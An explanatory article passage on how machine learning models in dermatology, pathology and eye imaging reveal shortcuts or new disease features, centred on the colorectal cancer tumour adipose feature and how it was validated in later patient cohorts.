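DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the effect of the tint by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and rerunning the classifiers. One classifier, DeepDerm, rated pinker images as more benign, while another, Scanoma, rated them as more malignant, as the pairs had suggested. The largest average change from any colour shift was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change a diagnosis.

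This experiment is stronger evidence than the pairs because it changed only the colour, while the generative network often changed several things at once. For example, when the surrounding skin became darker, the dermatologists could not tell whether the classifier was responding to skin tone or lighting. The dermatologists could also report only what they could see and describe, so the audit may have missed signals like those that let models recognise race in X-rays.

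#### What editing leaves open

Editing an image shows which features a model uses, but not whether they are linked to disease in patients. For example, brown spots on the surrounding skin can be a sign of age or past exposure to the sun, which is a risk factor for melanoma. The spots might therefore genuinely correlate with melanoma even though they do not cause it. Some classifiers treated them as a sign of melanoma and others as a sign of harmless growths. To find out which were right, researchers would need to compare how common melanoma is in patients with and without the spots.

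Hair is a similar example. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the senior researchers, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. Someone could check this by counting the training images that show hair. In the dermatoscope pairs, however, hair usually went with a benign answer, so her explanation could apply only to some of the classifiers.

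External validation, which tests a whole model at a new site, does not show whether a particular correlation holds there either, because it tests all the model's correlations together. None of the five classifiers performed well on 282 images from Stanford's clinics, the only collection in the study that was certainly not used to train them. Reliance on colour or lighting may have contributed, but this collection also contained rarer diseases and more varied skin tones. To test the correlation between hair and melanoma, researchers have to measure hair and diagnoses at the new site and compare them directly.

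The table shows what to expect from each test when a feature does not cause the disease.

| Test | Chance correlation | Shortcut | Genuine but non-causal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the definition in advance | Less likely to arise | Remains | Remains |
| Measure every eligible record | Usually shrinks | Remains | Remains |
| Match or adjust for confounders | Usually remains | Disappears if the records include its source | Weakens or disappears if the records include the common cause |
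| Repeat in held-out patients from the same hospitals | Usually disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Repeat at other hospitals | Usually disappears | Disappears unless they collect data in the same way | Remains |
| Change the feature in patients | Outcome stays the same | Outcome stays the same | Outcome stays the same |
| Edit the feature in images | Prediction changes if the model uses it | Prediction changes if the model uses it | Prediction changes if the model uses it |

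## Finding new medical correlations from groups of similar cases

The Stanford doctors tested only risk factors that they already suspected from a girl's condition. A model can suggest possible risk factors that nobody has thought of, because training rewards any pattern that predicts the outcome. Researchers have to put such a pattern into words before they can test it, which usually takes four steps.

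1. **Look for unexplained accuracy.** Train a model on the outcome and check whether it adds anything to the known risk factors.
2. **Group similar cases.** Use a network to gather patients, or small patches of their images, that look alike, and find the groups that go with high predictions.
3. **Name what they share.** Ask experts to describe the common feature.
4. **Measure the feature afresh.** Have people score it in new patients, without the model, and compare the scores with outcomes.

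### A survival model for colorectal cancer

The clearest example comes from Graz in Austria. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network on microscope slides from 3,652 patients to predict who would die of the disease. The patients' cancer had grown deep into the bowel wall or reached nearby lymph nodes, but had not spread to distant organs (stages II and III). The network received patches of tumour tissue and survival times, but no list of features to look for.

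The researchers tested it on two more groups from the same institution. The table gives the AUC for predicting death from the cancer within five years.

| Test group | Patients | Nine known factors | Model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases from 1984–2007 | 1,239 | 0.678 | 0.698 | 0.733 |
| Cases from 2008–2013 | 738 | 0.683 | 0.686 | 0.721 |

The model alone was about as accurate as the nine known factors, which included age, tumour grade and depth of growth. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, so the model had learned something that the nine factors didn't cover. But it could have learned one of several other known risk factors missing from the records, such as tumour budding, in which small groups of cancer cells break away from the tumour's edge.

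### From 200 groups of patches to one named feature

Wulczyn and colleagues computed embeddings for 100,000 patches of tumour tissue, each about half a millimetre wide. They used a general image-similarity network trained on everyday photographs, like the one behind SMILY, rather than the survival model. They then sorted the patches into 200 groups with the k-means algorithm, which starts with 200 points, assigns each patch to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its patches, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

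For each patient, the researchers calculated the share of tumour patches in each group and used the shares to predict the survival model's score:

score ≈ b₀ + b₁ × share in group 1 + … + b₂₀₀ × share in group 200

The shares accounted for 73% of the variation in scores in the first test group and 80% in the second. The known factors accounted for 18%. Ten of the 200 groups alone accounted for about 60%.

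A different network had produced the groups, so Wulczyn and colleagues also ran the survival model on individual patches. Patches from one group scored 2.76 on average, far above the next highest group at 0.97. Patches in which cancer had invaded blood or lymph vessels, a long-established sign of poor prognosis, averaged only 1.03.

Pathologists then described each of the ten groups using 15 typical patches, each from a different patient. They recorded the amounts of tumour, fat, connective tissue and immune cells on a form, without knowing the model's predictions or the patients' outcomes, because a pathologist who knew that a group was high-risk might look for signs of danger in it. The patches in the highest-scoring group showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to a lot of fat, a pattern the researchers named the tumour adipose feature, or TAF.

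A tumour surrounded by fat has usually grown deep, because much of the fat around the bowel lies outside its muscle layer. TAF may therefore predict survival partly because it reflects depth. But depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because TAF still predicted survival among patients whose tumours were all in the same depth category, T3, although depth varies somewhat within that category.

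The share of TAF patches alone gave an AUC of 0.661 in the first test group and 0.682 in the second, where it did almost as well as the whole model. These figures may be slightly too high because the researchers picked TAF out of 200 groups after running the model on the same patients. They needed new patients for a fair test.

To test whether people could recognise the feature, two pathologists and three other team members studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches, and then judged 200 new ones. The pathologists agreed with the algorithm on 87.0% and 90.5% of patches, and the others on 90.0% to 95.5%. The pathologists may have done slightly worse because they were applying medical concepts to a group that an algorithm had formed by appearance.

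### Scoring the feature under a microscope

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues report a test of TAF on new patients, 258 consecutive cases treated in Monza between 2013 and 2015. Two Italian pathologists examined the original glass slides under a microscope without knowing the patients' outcomes. They found no TAF in 138 patients, TAF in one place in 26, TAF in several places in 31, and widespread TAF in 63.

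The two pathologists initially gave the same score out of four in 72% of cases. They agreed 90% of the time on whether TAF was widespread. Because most tumours did not have widespread TAF, they would often have agreed by chance, which the kappa statistic corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.69, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For vessel invasion, which pathologists already report routinely, L'Imperio and colleagues cite values of only 0.23 to 0.28 on ordinary slides.

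After four years, 34 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). The hazard ratios below compare death rates after adjustment for cancer stage, so a ratio of 2 means twice the death rate.

| Comparison | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Several places or widespread, against one place or none | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
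| Widespread, against none | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |
| Several places, against none | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| One place, against none | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |

The top row shows the main comparison, which the researchers had chosen in advance. It was significant for death from any cause but not for death from the cancer, perhaps because only 36 patients had a recorded cancer death. All the extra risk came from widespread TAF. L'Imperio and colleagues say the association depends on the quantity of TAF, but the results fit a threshold at least as well. Widespread TAF remained a significant predictor after adjustment for age, sex, tumour grade and other factors, though only narrowly for cancer deaths (hazard ratio 2.19, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.75).

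This is good evidence against the most worrying kind of shortcut. If the survival model had relied on the Graz scanner or on digital processing, pathologists using glass slides in another country would not have found the same link. But this check covered only one hospital, and both pathologists were members of the research team.

### The same feature found by eye

Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes this work as the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The feature was not entirely new. According to *Recent advances of pathomics in colorectal cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, Kather and colleagues had already linked fat on tissue slides to poor outcomes. Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had also independently described a similar feature by examining slides themselves. Their version,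 called SARIFA, requires tumour cells to touch fat cells at the tumour's advancing edge, with no connective tissue or inflammation in between.

In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) checked whether TAF patches showed tumour cells in direct contact with fat cells. All 25 of the most typical TAF patches did, as did 117 of all 175 TAF patches they reviewed from the original study, but none of the 125 patches without TAF did. In the remaining TAF patches, connective tissue, inflammation or mucus separated the tumour from the fat, or the supposed cancer cells were actually immune or nerve cells.

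The algorithm had therefore put several different things into one group. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* found a similar group of patches containing fat and inflammation, and warns that there may be no precise definition that fits every patch in such a group.

Among 138 patients whose tumours had no direct contact with fat, 45 still had TAF, but their survival was not significantly worse than that of the other 93. The added risk may be limited to tumours in contact with fat, in which case the experts' first description was too broad. However, 138 patients are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and overall survival tended to be shorter in those with TAF.

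Evidence for the narrower feature has grown since then. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) pooled the published studies in *Direct tumour‐adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area*. In seven cohorts with 5,932 patients, those whose tumours touched fat died of the cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). In one study, contact with fat still predicted cancer deaths after adjusting for tumour budding, so it is probably not just a proxy for budding. All of the studies were retrospective, and they tested the pathologists' feature rather than TAF itself. Still, they make it much less likely that the Graz model had found a correlation that exists only in its archive.

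#### Comparing the highest and lowest scores

Researchers can also compare the cases a model scores highest with those it scores lowest. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, using a different survival model and more than 4,000 patients from Germany, Australia and the United States. In each of four cohorts, pathologists reviewed the 20 tumours with the highest scores and the 20 with the lowest. The high-scoring tumours much more often touched fat, showed heavy budding and had very abnormal cells.

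In a separate analysis of 349 patients, direct contact between the tumour and fat multiplied the odds of a high-risk score by 8.4, after adjustment for depth and lymph node spread. So a second model, trained on other patients, had picked up the same feature. But the pathologists were scoring features they already knew, a method better suited to confirming a discovery than to making one. They also noticed an unusual cell type, signet-ring cells, in four of the highest-scoring tumours, but that is too few to draw a conclusion from.

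Tumour depth, lymph node spread and contact with fat together explained only 30% of the variation in this model's scores. Shortcuts or undiscovered signs of disease could account for some of the rest. Black patients in the American cohort were also more likely to be in the high-risk group, although their numbers were small. The study does not establish whether this reflects the tumours, the patients' access to care or a flaw in the model.

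### Generated images in place of patients

Fifteen patches from 15 patients differ in many ways besides the one that matters. A generative model can avoid this by redrawing one patient's image with a single feature changed. But DeGrave and colleagues' altered skin photographs often changed in several ways at once. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow intended to separate such changes.

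The researchers first train a classifier, for example to detect low haemoglobin (a sign of anaemia) in photographs of the eye. They then train a generator to convert each photograph into a list of numbers and redraw the photograph from that list. The redrawn image has to resemble the original and produce the same classifier output, so the generator must preserve the features the classifier uses. Next, a program changes one number at a time and runs the classifier on each redrawn image. It keeps the numbers that most often shift the output by more than 0.15, and produces pairs of images with each of these numbers raised and lowered. Finally, a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists discusses what visibly changes in the images and why it might help the classifier.

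Lang and colleagues applied this to eight tasks involving chest X-rays and photographs of the outside and back of the eye. Some of the changes were well-known signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart on an abnormal X-ray, but others clearly were not. For example, thicker eyeliner made the classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin. It also raised the predicted probability that the patient was a woman, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. The panel concluded that sex was probably a confounder. Researchers could check this by testing whether eyeliner still predicts low haemoglobin among women of the same age.

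The most interesting candidate was a pale eyelid margin, which raised the predicted probability of poorly controlled diabetes. The panel suggested it might be a subtle sign of disease in the glands along the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes, but also listed makeup and irritants as possible causes. Nobody in the study measured eyelid paleness in new patients, so this finding is at roughly the same stage as TAF was before the Monza study. It also started from weaker evidence, because the diabetes classifier reached an AUC of only 0.70, while Lang and colleagues wanted about 0.8 or more.

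#### A procedure from economics

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a similar approach outside medicine, using the example of how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whom to jail before trial. An algorithm given only the pixels of defendants' mug shots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. People then interacted with the algorithm, using generated faces, to work out which facial features might influence judges.

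As in the cancer study, the algorithm first made accurate but unexplained predictions, and people then put the pattern into words. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that producing hypotheses is valuable in itself and that their procedure would work on any large, complex data set. Their algorithm learned to predict judges' decisions rather than what defendants later did. A medical model trained on doctors' diagnoses could likewise reveal a feature that influences doctors but has nothing to do with the disease.

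#### What each kind of image can show

Generated images isolate what a model responds to better than similar real cases do. A doctor looking at the real nearest neighbours of a patient with low haemoglobin would probably notice that most were women, and might never think of the eyeliner. Two generated versions of the same eye that differ only in eyeliner make its effect on the model obvious. They also show the direction of the effect, which a set of similar patients does not.

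Real patients, unlike generated ones, have outcomes, medical records and tissue for further tests, and researchers can count how many of them have a feature. In the 2024 comparison, Reitsam and colleagues looked up gene activity and found that two genes involved in processing fat were more active in tumours with TAF. This supports a biological explanation, although some of the activity may have come from fat cells in the samples.

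Real patches also show that a pattern exists in the body. Lang and colleagues warn that a generator can produce unrealistic images if it changes a number too much, and that experts sometimes could not describe the change they saw. Their method works best on standardised images and needs a lot of data and computing power. Researchers can use generated pairs to suggest a feature and then test it on real patients.

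Neither removes confounding. The generator is trained on the same photographs as the classifier, so if the women in them wear more eyeliner than the men, its images will reproduce the classifier's reliance on eyeliner.

### Explanations that would fit any result

Experts who see a group of similar images can nearly always suggest why the group might matter. The study by Lang and colleagues tests this by accident, because its results section links darker, overexposed X-rays to a prediction of abnormality, while its abstract links underexposed ones. The panel explained the link by saying that portable X-rays vary more in exposure and usually come from sicker patients. That would fit either link, so it gives no reason to believe one over the other.

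Other findings were the opposite of what the panel expected. A higher collarbone made a classifier less likely to predict that a patient was Black. Collarbones look higher on portable X-rays, which the panel expected to be more common among Black patients because they are hospitalised at higher rates. The panel suggested that the portable images in this archive might include relatively more white patients. It also considered curvature of the spine as an explanation, but that too would have had the opposite effect, and the panel called for further investigation.

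Similarly, a pale ring around the cornea lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled diabetes, even though both the ring and higher blood sugar become more common with age. The panel pointed out that the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. This explanation may well be right, but the panel looked for it only after the result had contradicted their first expectation.

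The researchers who found TAF also had several explanations for it. Fat in the bowel wall might reflect obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, fat cells might help tumours grow, or the pattern might simply be a sign of an irregular tumour edge. The reason to believe that TAF predicts survival is the results from new patients, not any of these explanations.

Explanations are useful when they lead to a test that could fail, as the suggestion about depth did. As a simple safeguard, researchers could show experts a feature without saying whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, and ask them to write down which they expect. If the experts guessed right only half the time, their later explanations would deserve little weight. Researchers could also mix in groups of random patches, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with sentences.

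### Telling a discovery from a shortcut

A new sign of disease and a shortcut look the same when researchers first find them, because both improve predictions and neither is in the textbooks. In the Graz study, the procedure that found TAF also found a group of out-of-focus tissue patches, one of the ten groups that pathologists described. This group was associated with lower risk scores. Blur is not a sign of mild cancer, so the model may have used it as a shortcut, but the low scores could also reflect the tumour in these patches, most of which was low-grade.

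Here the experts could tell which feature was suspicious because they recognized blur, but they would have no such clue for a feature that looks like tissue. If a laboratory in Graz had cut or stained the slides of sicker patients differently, a pathologist might have mistaken the result for a biological pattern.

A third possibility is that the feature stands in for a known risk factor. Eyeliner may predict low haemoglobin at any hospital where women wear it, so the correlation could pass a test at a new site. But a doctor who knew the patient's age and sex would learn nothing more from it.

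One response is to reject every correlation that has no accepted explanation. This would protect patients from many shortcuts, but it would have ended the work on TAF in 2021. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that models find 100 unfamiliar features, 10 genuine and 90 spurious. Experts can find a plausible explanation for 90% of the genuine features and 80% of the spurious ones. When the features are tested at another hospital, 80% of the genuine ones and 10% of the spurious ones pass.

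| Rule for keeping a feature | Genuine features kept | Spurious features kept | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Keep only what medicine already accepts | 0 | 0 | – |
| Keep what experts can explain | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Keep what passes at one other hospital | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Keep what passes at two other hospitals | 6.4 | 0.9 | 88% |

Asking experts for an explanation barely helps, because they can find one for almost any feature. Testing at other hospitals helps a great deal, but a feature in this example that passes one such test is still about as likely to be spurious as genuine. The last row assumes that the two tests are independent, which they are not if the hospitals share a source of bias.

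The right response to an unfamiliar correlation therefore depends on how it will be used. A doctor treating a patient has good reason to distrust a prediction based on an untested feature. But a researcher who discards the feature for the same reason may miss a discovery, and keeping it as a hypothesis puts no one at risk.

Few hypotheses of this kind have reached the clinic. As of 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no case in which pathologists routinely used a tissue feature first discovered by a deep learning model.
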